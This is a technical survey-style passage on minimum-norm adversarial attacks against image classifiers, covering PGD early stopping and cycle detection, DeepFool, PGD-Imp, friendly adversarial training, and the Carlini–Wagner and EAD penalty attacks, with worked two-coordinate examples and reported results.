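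In the last experiment, Shirian and colleagues took uncapped perturbations for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clipped every coordinate to 16/255 after the attack had finished, and compared them with perturbations from attacks that enforced the same cap throughout. APGD-L1 succeeded 46.7% of the time with clipping afterwards and 92.2% with the cap enforced throughout. For FMN-L1, the success rates were 3.8% and 91.9%.

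Both methods satisfy the same constraints, but clipping discards part of the perturbation without replacing it. In the two-coordinate example, with an ℓ1 budget of 0.6 and a cap of 0.3, the best uncapped perturbation is (0.1, 0.5). Clipping turns it into (0.1, 0.3), which has an ℓ1 norm of 0.4 and a margin of 0.5, so the attack fails. A search that applies the cap throughout moves the lost 0.2 to the first coordinate and finds (0.3, 0.3), with a margin of −0.1, so the attack succeeds.

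FMN-L1 probably loses more than APGD-L1 because it searches for the smallest successful perturbation and ends just past the decision boundary, where almost any reduction restores the correct label. APGD-L1 uses its budget to go further past the boundary, and about half of its perturbations went far enough to still succeed after being reduced. A tester who wants a perturbation to meet several limits should therefore include all of them in the projection at every step.

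## Stopping the attack when the label changes

A tester can often keep PGD from using its whole budget by checking the predicted label after every step and ending the attack once the label is wrong. The check adds almost no computation, because the forward pass that gives the label is also needed to compute the next gradient. Doldo, Everett and colleagues report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the standard PGD implementations in three popular attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, omit the check and run every planned iteration.

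### Three rules called early stopping

"Early stopping" can mean stopping an attack at the first success, when the loss no longer falls, or when the attack begins to repeat itself. Of these, only the first is meant to make the perturbation smaller. It can't lower the success rate, since it ends only runs that have already succeeded. It can raise the rate slightly if the tester would otherwise check only the final image, because a later step may move the image back across the decision boundary.

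Stopping when the loss stalls suits attacks whose loss includes a penalty on size, because they can keep shrinking the perturbation long after the first success. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, implements this rule as an option named ABORT_EARLY. After each tenth of the planned iterations (every 1,000 if 10,000 are planned), the code compares the loss with its value at the previous check and ends the run unless the loss has fallen by at least 0.01%. The loss can stall before the attack succeeds, so the rule can end a run that has found no successful perturbation. The code keeps the smallest successful perturbation found so far, so stopping early saves time but may miss a later improvement. Because the code sums the loss over a batch of images, one image that is still improving can keep the others running.

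The same option name, ABORT_EARLY, has a different meaning in Carlini's (2016) code for ℓ0 attacks, *l0_attack.py*. There it ends the gradient descent at the first valid solution, although the file's documentation also describes it as a remedy for a stalled descent. Stopping at the first success makes sense because each descent is one round of a longer search. After each success, the code restores some of the pixels that matter least to their original values, prevents further changes to them, and attacks again with the rest. The search ends when a round fails.

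A software library can also combine both rules. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* has a "fast" switch, which makes the attack return the first adversarial example it finds, and an "abort_early" switch, which stops the attack when the loss stalls. Both are on by default. A tester who wants to measure the smallest perturbation should turn "fast" off, because otherwise the attack returns before trying to shrink the perturbation.

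### Detecting when PGD repeats itself

Stopping at the first success saves no time on images where the attack never succeeds. On a robust model, these images account for nearly all the computation. For one ImageNet classifier that Doldo and colleagues tested, the attack with a limit of 1,000 iterations used 29.1 million iterations in total, about 99.9% of them on images where it failed.

Their remedy relies on the fact that in basic PGD, with a fixed step size and no momentum, the next perturbation depends only on the current one. If the attack returns to an earlier perturbation, it will repeat the steps that followed the first visit. None of those steps changed the label, so the tester can stop and count the attack on that image as a failure.

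A small example shows how a cycle forms. Suppose the ℓ∞ budget is 0.2, the step size is 0.05, and the loss always rises with δ₁ but is highest at δ₂ = 0.07. From δ = (0, 0), sign steps lead to (0.05, 0.05), (0.10, 0.10), (0.15, 0.05) and (0.20, 0.10). Projection then holds the first coordinate at its limit, while the second keeps jumping over 0.07 because the step is too long to land on it. The fifth step gives (0.20, 0.05) and the sixth returns to (0.20, 0.10), where the attack was after four steps. With a limit of 1,000 iterations, stopping here saves 994.

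On real networks, the cycles that Doldo and colleagues saw also lay on the edge of the permitted set, and many were two steps long. Cycles of four or more steps were more common on CIFAR images than on ImageNet. To recognise a repeat without storing every perturbation, they take the dot product of δ with a fixed random vector and store a hash of the result. Two different perturbations could give the same hash and stop the attack too soon, but in their tests every model had the same robust accuracy with and without the stopping rule.

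The tests used twelve adversarially robust classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 iterations and a step size of ε/4. The budget ε was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the CIFAR images. Both versions of the attack stopped at the first success, so the savings come from cycle detection alone.

| Data set | Models | Reduction in iterations for each model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42%, 90%, 91%, 91%, 92% |
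| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46%, 95%, 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 2%, 2%, 96%, 96% |

A 90% reduction in iterations makes the attack ten times shorter, and a 96% reduction makes it about 25 times shorter. For most models, running time fell by nearly as much as the number of iterations. On the two CIFAR-100 models with almost no reduction, most of the images on which the attack failed had not entered a cycle after 1,000 iterations, and the extra checks made the run up to 2% slower. The reduction also depends on the iteration limit. With a limit of 100 instead of 1,000, it was between 20% and 60% in several cases.

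A tester could use the saved iterations for new random starts. Doldo and colleagues tried this on the seven CIFAR models with 500 iterations per image, restarting from a new point whenever they detected a cycle. Robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points, so the restarts found few new failures.

The guarantee holds only if the same input always gives the same gradient and the same step. Momentum, a changing step size or randomness inside the model would break it, because the attack could then return to an earlier perturbation and leave it in a new direction. Cycle detection does not change the reported perturbation sizes, because it ends only failed runs, which have no successful perturbation to measure.

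### How much smaller the perturbation becomes

When PGD succeeds, it usually does so within a few iterations. Successful attacks took a median of three iterations on eleven of the twelve robust models and two on the other. Doldo and colleagues also found a median of three for an undefended ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255. With steps of 1/255 and no random start, three iterations can change an intensity by at most 3/255, so stopping there leaves at least a quarter of the budget unused.

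The step size limits how far past the boundary the attack can go. The label was still correct before the last step, and a step of length α in ℓ2 adds at most α to the norm. In the two-coordinate example, where the minimum is 0.4, an attack with steps of 0.15 stops at a norm of 0.45, and one with steps of 0.03 stops at 0.42. The smaller steps reduce the excess from 0.05 to 0.02, but the attack needs 14 of them instead of three.

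Stopping early does not correct a poor direction. The ℓ2 steps in the example go straight towards the nearest boundary point, whereas sign steps generally do not. Suppose the margin were 2 − (δ₁ + 7δ₂). The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary would be (0.04, 0.28), with a norm of 0.283. Sign steps change both coordinates equally and reach the boundary at (0.25, 0.25), with a norm of 0.354, which is 25% larger than necessary however small the steps are. For a linear classifier with many normally distributed weights, the ratio of the two norms is on average √(π/2), or about 1.25.

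Stopping also does not undo changes that turned out to be useless. On a curved loss, the gradient in the first few steps may be largest in coordinates that matter little at the decision boundary. The attack keeps those changes unless a later gradient reverses them, and stopping early leaves fewer steps for that to happen.

Sign steps also make the overshoot larger in ℓ2 than the step size suggests, because they change every coordinate. On a 224×224 colour image, a sign step of 1/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.52, so an attack with that step size is unlikely to return a perturbation with a much smaller ℓ2 norm.

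### DeepFool

An attack can also choose each step so that it should end exactly on the boundary. DeepFool does this with its linear estimate of the margin, and stops once the label changes. For a model with two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the step

r = −L · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂²,

where L is the margin and ∇L its gradient at the current point. The tester doesn't need to choose a step size, because the steps shorten by themselves as the margin shrinks.

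In the linear example, the first step gives the exact answer, (0.24, 0.32). On a curved margin, the attack can approach the boundary without crossing it. Suppose the margin at distance r along some direction is (1 − r)² − 0.25, which is zero at r = 0.5. DeepFool moves to 0.375, then to 0.4875, then to 0.4998, and every further step also falls short. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which here gives 0.51, past the boundary.

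When the margin falls faster than its linear estimate, DeepFool's first step goes too far. If the margin at distance r from the input is 0.2 − r − 5r², the boundary is at r = 0.124, but the slope at the start is −1, so DeepFool moves to 0.2. The label has changed, so the attack stops there, with a perturbation 62% longer than necessary even before DeepFool adds its extra 2%. PGD can overshoot by at most the step size the tester chose, while DeepFool's overshoot depends on how well the linear estimate fits.

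The estimate was good enough for DeepFool to find smaller perturbations than two earlier attacks in the original tests. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation by the norm of the image and averaged the results. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average was 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for FGSM. Part of this 25-fold gap arose because they ran FGSM with the same ε on every image, the smallest that made the model misclassify 90% of them, so images that needed only a small change received a large one. DeepFool had a much smaller advantage over the attack from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which searches for a small perturbation for each image. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the averages were 0.030 for DeepFool and 0.039 for the older attack, which took more than 7 seconds per image, compared with 0.22 seconds for DeepFool.

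### PGD-Imp, line by line

PGD-Imp keeps PGD's sign steps but makes them small and stops at the first success. Li and colleagues define it on the 8-bit scale, so a budget of ε = 8 means eight levels out of 255. The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose the number of steps T and a coefficient ηₜ for each step t, rising linearly from near 0 to 1.
2. Set β = ε / (η₁ + … + η_T) and give step t the size αₜ = ηₜβ. The step sizes then add up to ε, so the attack needs no projection.
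3. Start from the original image x, without a random start.
4. At step t, change every intensity by αₜ in the direction of the sign of the gradient. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class, and a targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class.
5. Make a copy of the image and round its intensities to whole numbers.
6. If the rounded copy is identical to x, go on to the next step. Otherwise, give the copy to the model. Stop an untargeted attack if the label is not equal to the true class, and a targeted attack if it is equal to the target.
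7. Return the rounded copy.

The test in step 6 must use "not equal" for an untargeted attack. An equals sign there would stop the attack while the model's prediction was still correct. If no step succeeds, the attack still returns its last rounded copy, so the tester has to check the label afterwards. The published algorithm also has no line that keeps intensities between 0 and 255, so an implementation needs to add one.

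Rounding affects only the copy. The attack continues from the unrounded image, so changes smaller than one level can accumulate. Each test requires an extra forward pass, because the label is computed from the rounded copy and the gradient from the unrounded image.

The step sizes determine when the first test can take place. With ε = 8, T = 100 and ηₜ = t/100, the first step changes each intensity by 0.0016 of a level and the last by 0.158. The steps add up to half a level, enough to survive rounding, at step 25. The first image that the attack tests therefore differs from x only in the coordinates whose gradient has kept almost the same sign throughout, because rounding returns all the others to their original values.

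On ResNet-50 the attack stopped after 34.2 steps on average. After 34 steps, no intensity can have moved by more than 0.94 of a level, which rounds to one. Li and colleagues describe the attack as changing each pixel by one level on average, but the mean ℓ2 norm they report, 0.89, implies fewer changes. If every changed coordinate moves by 1/255, that norm corresponds to about 51,500 coordinates, or a third of those in a 224×224 colour image.

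To separate the effects of the small steps and the stopping rule, Li and colleagues added each to PGD on its own. They attacked ResNet-50 with ε = 2/255 and a limit of 100 steps:

| Attack | Mean steps used | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 | 100% | 2.44 |
| PGD with the step schedule | 100 | 99.9% | 1.75 |
| PGD with stopping | 9.9 | 100% | 1.60 |
| PGD-Imp (both) | 56.3 | 99.9% | 0.86 |

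Stopping and small steps together reduce the norm by more than their separate reductions would suggest, which multiplied would give about 1.15. This is probably because each change removes a limit on the other. Li and colleagues describe ordinary PGD as using whole-number steps, and a single step of one level has a norm of about 1.52, close to the 1.60 achieved with stopping alone. With small steps but no stopping rule, the attack crosses the boundary and continues to step 100.

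The shape of the step-size schedule matters much less. In a separate test with ε = 8/255, equal small steps with stopping gave a mean norm of 0.96, rising steps gave 0.89, and falling steps gave 1.03. Taking small steps and stopping at the first success therefore gives most of the improvement over ordinary PGD. The budget also loses most of its effect, since PGD-Imp's norm was 0.89 with ε = 8/255 and 0.86 with ε = 2/255.

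### Whether small norms make perceptual losses unnecessary

Li and colleagues draw a wider conclusion from these results. Other attacks try to hide their changes, for instance by measuring colour differences as people see them or by confining the changes to fine detail. Li and colleagues argue that such additions may be unnecessary, because an attack that barely crosses the boundary is hard to see anyway. They compared PGD-Imp with three such attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The results for ResNet-50 were:

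| Attack | How it hides changes | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 norm | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | Removes image detail | 96.8% | 3.17 | 0.0061 |
| PerC-AL | Uses a perceptual colour distance | 98.8% | 2.05 | 0.0029 |
| SSAH | Confines changes to fine detail | 99.7% | 2.65 | 0.0021 |
| PGD-Imp | Has no perceptual term | 100% | 0.89 | 0.0003 |

The LPIPS figures are the best evidence for the argument because LPIPS measures visual difference. A perceptual attack may accept a larger ℓ2 norm in exchange for changes that are harder to see, so a larger ℓ2 norm alone is not evidence against it. But the perceptual attacks also had higher LPIPS than PGD-Imp. PGD-Imp also had the lowest LPIPS on the three other classifiers and in a targeted test where the goal was the class to which ResNet-50 assigned the lowest probability.

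However, all four classifiers were undefended, and a perturbation of one intensity level is enough to change the label of such models. A perturbation that small is hard to see wherever the attack places it. An adversarially trained model requires a larger perturbation, and its location in the image could then affect how visible it is. Li and colleagues tested no adversarially trained models, so their results don't show that perceptual losses are unnecessary for them.

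The comparison also leaves out minimum-norm attacks, which are PGD-Imp's closest competitors. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both search for small ℓ2 perturbations without a perceptual loss, and Rony and colleagues described Carlini–Wagner as the state of the art for this years before PGD-Imp. If these attacks found even smaller perturbations, the case against perceptual losses on undefended models would be stronger, but PGD-Imp would no longer be its best example. Li and colleagues also ran the perceptual attacks with their default settings, so the results don't show how those attacks would do with PGD-Imp's small steps and stopping rule.

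### Early-stopped PGD in adversarial training

Stopping early can also help train a model. In standard adversarial training, each round uses PGD to find the perturbation that raises the loss most, then adjusts the model to classify the result correctly. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2020) argues that these examples can be too difficult. PGD may push an image far across the boundary, into a region that also contains ordinary images of the other class. The model then has to give different labels to inputs that it represents similarly, which can reduce its accuracy on unperturbed images.

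Their alternative, friendly adversarial training, uses examples that the model narrowly misclassifies. Among the permitted inputs that the model misclassifies, it looks for the one with the lowest loss, provided that the loss for the true class exceeds the loss for the predicted class by at least ρ. With the cross-entropy loss, this difference equals −L, where L is the margin, so the condition is L ≤ −ρ.

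Zhang and colleagues approximate this by running PGD for τ more steps after the first misclassification. In the two-coordinate example, with ℓ2 steps of 0.15 and a budget of 0.5, the attack with τ = 0 returns a perturbation with norm 0.45 and a margin of −0.25. With τ = 1, the attack takes one more step, projection reduces the perturbation's norm to 0.5, and the margin is −0.5. When τ equals the maximum number of steps, the method is ordinary PGD.

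Zhang and colleagues treat τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ, but the first is a distance in the input and the second is a difference in loss. In the example, a step of 0.15 changes the margin by 0.75 before projection, and it would change it by more on a model with a steeper margin. The same τ can therefore require different amounts of confidence from different models, or from one model at different stages of training.

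The examples get harder as the model improves. PGD fools an untrained model in a few steps, so the early examples are mild and take fewer passes to produce. Later in training, PGD needs more steps to fool the model, and the examples are harder. If PGD can't fool the model on an image, it runs for its full length, and friendly and standard training use the same example.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the problem with ordinary PGD by training an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotting the output of its seventh layer. The classes were clearly separate for unperturbed images and heavily mixed for images from 20-step PGD. They stayed mostly separate when PGD stopped at the first misclassification. The plots show the mixing but not how much of the lost accuracy it explains.

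Zhang and colleagues report that their method improves accuracy on unperturbed images and keeps robust accuracy competitive. They conclude that robustness need not reduce ordinary accuracy at all, but "competitive" robust accuracy does not by itself support that claim. Checking it requires both accuracies for the same model. Early-stopped PGD produces milder training examples than full PGD, but it is no weaker for measuring robust accuracy, which depends only on whether the attack succeeds, not on how far past the boundary it goes.

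## Adding a norm penalty to the loss

An attack that stops at its first success does not shrink the perturbation it has found. With a norm penalty in the loss, the attack can keep shrinking the perturbation after the label has changed. It is hard to choose how much weight to give the norm relative to misclassification.

### The L-BFGS attack

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* dropped the condition that the model must predict the target class and minimised a weighted sum instead:

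minimise c·‖δ‖₂ + J_t(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Here J_t is the cross-entropy for the target class t, which falls as the model gives t a higher probability. The attack is usually called L-BFGS, after its optimiser, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and accepts box constraints directly. For a neural network, the method finds an approximate minimum, though it would find the exact one if the loss were convex.

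In this formula c multiplies the norm, so a larger c gives a smaller perturbation, and if c is too large the perturbation causes no error. The paper describes a line search for the "minimum c" that reaches the target, but the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still succeeds. The two-coordinate example shows this when treated as a two-class problem with J_t = log(1 + e^L). A weight of 2 gives a norm of 0.48, which succeeds. A weight of 2.5 gives exactly 0.40, which is on the boundary, and a weight of 3 gives 0.32, which fails.

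Carlini and Wagner instead put the weight c on the misclassification term, and the goal is then to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. Dividing the whole sum by c converts one convention to the other, so a weight of 4 on the norm is equivalent to a weight of 1/4 on the misclassification term. From here on, c is the weight on the misclassification term.

### The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack

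In its untargeted form, the Carlini–Wagner attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(L(δ), −κ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

For a targeted attack, L is replaced by a margin, which is the highest score of any other class minus the target's score. The confidence parameter κ sets how far past the decision boundary the attack should go. While the margin is above −κ, the second term pushes the input towards the target class. Once the margin reaches −κ, the second term is constant and has no gradient, so only the norm term acts, shrinking δ towards zero. The two terms therefore balance where the margin equals −κ.

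To satisfy the box constraint, Carlini and Wagner change variables. They optimise a vector w that can take any value and set

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the changed input lies between 0 and 1. The slope of the formula is 2v(1 − v) at intensity v, so the same small step in w moves a mid-grey intensity of 0.5 about 25 times as far as a near-white one of 0.99. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite w, so the implementation stretches the range slightly.

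They compared the tanh change of variables with two alternatives. One clips the image to the box after every step, which they warn can upset optimisers with momentum, because the optimiser does not account for the change clipping makes. The other puts the clipping inside the loss, where a coordinate that has gone far past the edge has no gradient to bring it back. With their best loss and random targets on handwritten digits, the average distances were 3.47 for the change of variables, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the loss. These results are a reason to avoid clipping inside the loss, but not to prefer tanh to clipping after each step. The test used Adam, which has momentum, yet the expected trouble with clipping after each step did not appear.

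Adam also adapts the step size for each coordinate. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, gave equally good solutions but took longer. Carlini and Wagner start from several random points, drawn from a ball around the input. The ball's radius is the norm of the best perturbation found so far.

The Carlini–Wagner attack found clearly smaller perturbations than DeepFool. On ImageNet, its untargeted perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.32, against 0.91 for DeepFool. Its averages for the easiest wrong class were 1.36 on handwritten digits and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. Both attacks succeeded on every image, but on the two smaller data sets Carlini–Wagner had nine runs per image, one for each wrong class.

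### Which misclassification term to use

Carlini and Wagner tested seven misclassification terms on 1,000 digits, with 20 search steps over c and 10,000 iterations per step. The table gives the average distance over successful attacks, then the success rate, for four of the terms, all with the change of variables.

| Misclassification term | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
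| Highest other probability minus target probability, no lower than 0 | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| 0.5 minus target probability, no lower than 0 | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Highest other logit minus target logit, no lower than 0 | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |

For the hardest target, the two terms built on probabilities succeeded on at most a quarter of the images, presumably the easy ones, which is probably why their perturbations seem the smallest. Among the terms that always succeeded, the logit difference gave perturbations 20% smaller than cross-entropy did for random targets and 22% smaller for the hardest. A smoothed version of the logit difference did almost as well.

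The distances in this test are useful mainly for comparing the terms with each other. The finished attack averages 1.76 on digits with random targets, about half the 3.47 in the table. If the table reports squared norms, that could explain the difference, since 1.76² is 3.1.

Softmax makes probabilities hard to balance against a norm penalty. When a model is confident, its probabilities hardly change near the original image but change quickly near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to move the image at the start is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large at the end, where the norm penalty has almost no effect. Logits change almost linearly on the straight line between the two images, so one value of c can balance the two terms along the whole line.

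According to Rony and colleagues, cross-entropy has two further problems. It has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the norm penalty. In an untargeted attack on a confident model, it also starts near zero and grows by several orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to find a suitable step size.

A poor loss can also make a weak model look robust. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened probabilities of another network, dividing the logits by a temperature T, such as 100, during training but not afterwards. Carlini and Wagner found that this made the average total size of the logits about 80 times larger. The softmax then saturates, and its gradient becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. L-BFGS with cross-entropy stops without making progress, but the same optimiser with a logit-based loss does not fail. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack succeeded on every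 image, and the average distance for random targets rose only from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

### What c does in the two-coordinate example

With the margin L(δ) = 2 − (3δ₁ + 4δ₂), the attack minimises

δ₁² + δ₂² + c · max(2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, −κ).

Before the cut-off, setting the gradient to zero gives 2δ₁ = 3c and 2δ₂ = 4c, so δ = (1.5c, 2c), with norm 2.5c and margin 2 − 12.5c. With κ = 0, the attack fails if c is below 0.16, because the margin is still positive. At c = 0.16 the input is on the boundary and the norm is 0.4. Any larger c also gives 0.4, because beyond the boundary only the norm term has a gradient. With κ = 1, the margin has to reach −1, which happens at c = 0.24, and the norm stays at 0.6 for any larger c.

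Without the cut-off, a larger c increases the error until both coordinates reach the edge of the box. The norm is 2.5c until the second coordinate reaches the edge at c = 0.25, and it stops growing at 0.71, when the first coordinate does too. A tester would therefore need exactly the right c, whereas with the cut-off any sufficiently large value gives the same solution in this example.

The solution for κ = 0 lies on the boundary, so it isn't a misclassification. Gradient descent also doesn't settle there. With c = 1 and a step size of 0.01, the norm of δ rises to 0.416 on the ninth step, then falls to 0.407 on the tenth and 0.399 on the eleventh, where the model classifies the input correctly again. An attack that returned its last perturbation could report a failure even though two earlier steps succeeded. Implementations therefore need to store the smallest successful perturbation found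 during the run.

A search over c can start with a very small value, multiply it by ten after every failure, and, after the first success, repeatedly test the midpoint between the largest failure and the smallest success. If the threshold is 0.16, a search starting from 0.001 fails at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and succeeds at 1. The midpoint tests succeed at 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, fail at 0.156, and succeed at 0.184. After nine trials, the threshold is known to lie between 0.156 and 0.184.

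In the linear example, too large a c does no harm because the gradient points the same way everywhere. On a curved loss, a large c means the distance penalty has little effect on the first steps. They follow the direction that reduces the misclassification term fastest, and the attack may end at a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner saw this when they varied c from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger.

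They therefore take the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best found at any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. A tester who needs more precision for a single image can compare perturbations from several successful values of c.

### Why one c does not fit every input

The example also explains why c has to vary. If the margin at the input is L and its gradient has length g, the linear calculation gives the smallest working weight as

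c = 2(L + κ) / g².

For L = 2, g = 5 and κ = 0 this is 0.16, as before. Doubling the margin doubles the required c, and halving the gradient quadruples it. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but it multiplies L by 10 and g² by 100, so with κ = 0 the required c falls to a tenth.

Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST with nine search steps and recorded the best c for each image. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of 65,536. If all the images had the same margin, the formula would produce this spread only if their gradients differed by a factor of 256. Adversarially trained models often required a higher c, as expected if their margins fall more slowly when the input changes.

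If c is fixed, as in some library versions, the attack fails on images that need a larger c and may return needlessly large perturbations on those that need a smaller one. Comparing two models at the same c is also unfair if one of them needs larger values. Searching over c for each image addresses both problems but takes a lot of computation. The attack's default setting, nine values of c with 1,000 iterations each, takes 9,000 gradients or 18,000 queries per image. The comparison of losses used 20 values with 10,000 iterations each, which takes 400,000 queries per image.

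Rony and colleagues add that penalty methods generally converge slowly and that a badly chosen c does the most harm when the attack has few iterations. Their own attack drops the penalty and needs about a hundredth of the iterations. Augmented Lagrangian methods keep the penalty and update the weight during the run.

### Penalties for ℓ0 and ℓ∞

The ℓ2 penalty works well with gradient descent because it is smooth. The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem by running their ℓ2 attack repeatedly in the ℓ0 search described earlier. To find the pixel that matters least, they multiply each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but it produced perturbations with 1.5 times as many pixels. On ImageNet with a random target, the attack changed 410 pixels on average,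 under half a per cent of a 299×299 image.

The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm is nonzero only at the largest coordinate. Suppose two coordinates have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. At each step, the misclassification term raises both by 0.01, and the penalty lowers the larger one by 0.02. The first goes to 0.49 and the second to 0.50. On the next step they swap back, and the attack can repeat this forever without reducing the maximum.

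Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on everything above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0),

where f is the misclassification term. If τ is 0.45 in the example above, both coordinates exceed it, so the penalty lowers both and the swapping ends. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution, and it stops when it cannot get below the threshold. For c, it starts with a low value and doubles it until the attack succeeds.

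The factor of 0.9 limits the precision. In the two-coordinate example the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation is 2/7, or 0.286. The threshold falls to 0.349, then 0.314, then 0.282, which is too small for any successful perturbation. The attack could therefore return a value as high as 0.314, about 10% too large.

This falling threshold brought smaller gains than the ℓ2 attack had. For random targets, the average ℓ∞ norm was 0.16 on digits and 0.013 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.19 and 0.014 for the iterated sign attack when the tester searched for the smallest ε on each image. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the sign attack found smaller perturbations, 0.0078 against 0.0092. The penalty did better on ImageNet, where random targets needed 0.006, compared with 0.01 for the sign attack.

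### Elastic-net attacks

An ℓ1 penalty favours perturbations that change few coordinates. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, combined it with the squared ℓ2 norm in an elastic-net penalty, a standard tool for selecting variables in statistics. (This is Pin-Yu Chen, not the Chen of the Frank–Wolfe attack.) Their attack, also called EAD, solves

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

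With β = 0 this is the Carlini–Wagner problem. In the two-coordinate example, if c is large enough to reach the boundary, the solution for β between 0 and 3 is

δ = ((12 − 4β)/50, (16 + 3β)/50).

At β = 0, the perturbation is the ℓ2 solution, (0.24, 0.32). At β = 1 it is (0.16, 0.38), and at β = 3 it is the ℓ1 solution, (0, 0.5). As β increases, the ℓ1 norm falls from 0.56 to 0.54 to 0.50, while the ℓ2 norm rises from 0.40 to 0.41 to 0.50.

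The tanh substitution fails with an ℓ1 penalty. Chen and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits and found that raising the penalty's weight β from 0 to 0.01 left the average ℓ1 norm almost unchanged (22.5 versus 22.3). The penalty pulls each coordinate towards zero with constant strength, however small the coordinate is, so an ordinary gradient step tends to overshoot zero instead of landing on it.

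After each gradient step, EAD instead applies the soft-thresholding used to project onto an ℓ1 budget, but shrinks every change by a fixed amount, β. It then clips the result to the box. With shrinkage, the same increase in β lowered the average ℓ1 norm from 22.6 to 13.6, but raised the ℓ2 norm from 1.95 to 2.40 and the ℓ∞ norm from 0.51 to 0.85.

EAD shrinks by β itself, whereas the textbook version of this method shrinks by the penalty weight times the step size. With EAD's initial step size of 0.01, the effective ℓ1 weight is therefore about 100β. Raising β too far also increases the ℓ1 norm. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ1 norm was smallest at β = 0.005 and 27% larger at β = 0.05.

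Chen and colleagues used β = 0.001 and random targets for their main comparison. The EAD figures below come from runs that kept the successful perturbation with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The last column gives the effective support, which is rough because it is calculated here from the average norms.

| Data set | Attack | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 22.5 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 130 |
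| MNIST | EAD | 14.1 | 2.21 | 0.77 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 98 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 232 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 108,000 |
| ImageNet | EAD | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.29 | 655 |

Both attacks succeeded on every image. They differed most on ImageNet, where EAD's perturbations were as concentrated as one that changes about 650 of the 268,203 coordinates by equal amounts. But EAD's largest change to any coordinate was nearly a third of the full range, ten times larger than the other attack's. A tester therefore has to decide which norm matters before choosing an attack.

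The rule for choosing among successful perturbations also affects the average ℓ1 norm. On CIFAR-10 with the same β, keeping the perturbation with the smallest elastic-net penalty gave an average of 8.2, compared with 6.1 for the rule used in the table, which keeps the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Selecting by ℓ1 norm is therefore the better choice when reporting ℓ1 norms.

### Raising κ to make an attack transfer

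κ should be zero when the goal is to measure the smallest perturbation. A larger κ is useful when the attacker wants an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. The second model's boundary is in a slightly different place, so a perturbation that barely crosses the first boundary may not cross the second. Suppose the second model has the margin 2.5 − (3δ₁ + 4δ₂), so that fooling it takes a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm above 0.5. The perturbation for κ = 0 has norm 0.4 and does not transfer, while the one for κ = 1 has norm 0.6 and does. On a linear model, each unit of κ adds 1/g to the norm, which is 0.2 here.

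Small perturbations sometimes transfer between models. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* tested this on handwritten digits. Examples made for a network with two layers of 100 units caused errors on 6.6% of images in a network with two layers of 200. In the other direction, the error rate was 20.3%. Random noise with a larger average change caused no errors in either network. Examples made for a heavily regularised linear classifier, which needed more than twice the distortion, caused errors on 48% and 47% of images in the two networks. Larger distortion may not be the only reason for these higher rates, because the source models also differed in kind.

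Carlini and Wagner tested how κ affects transfer between two digit classifiers trained on separate halves of the data. The transfer rate rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20, or at κ = 40 when the second model used defensive distillation. They conclude that anyone who proposes a defence should check that high-confidence examples from an undefended model do not transfer to the defended one.

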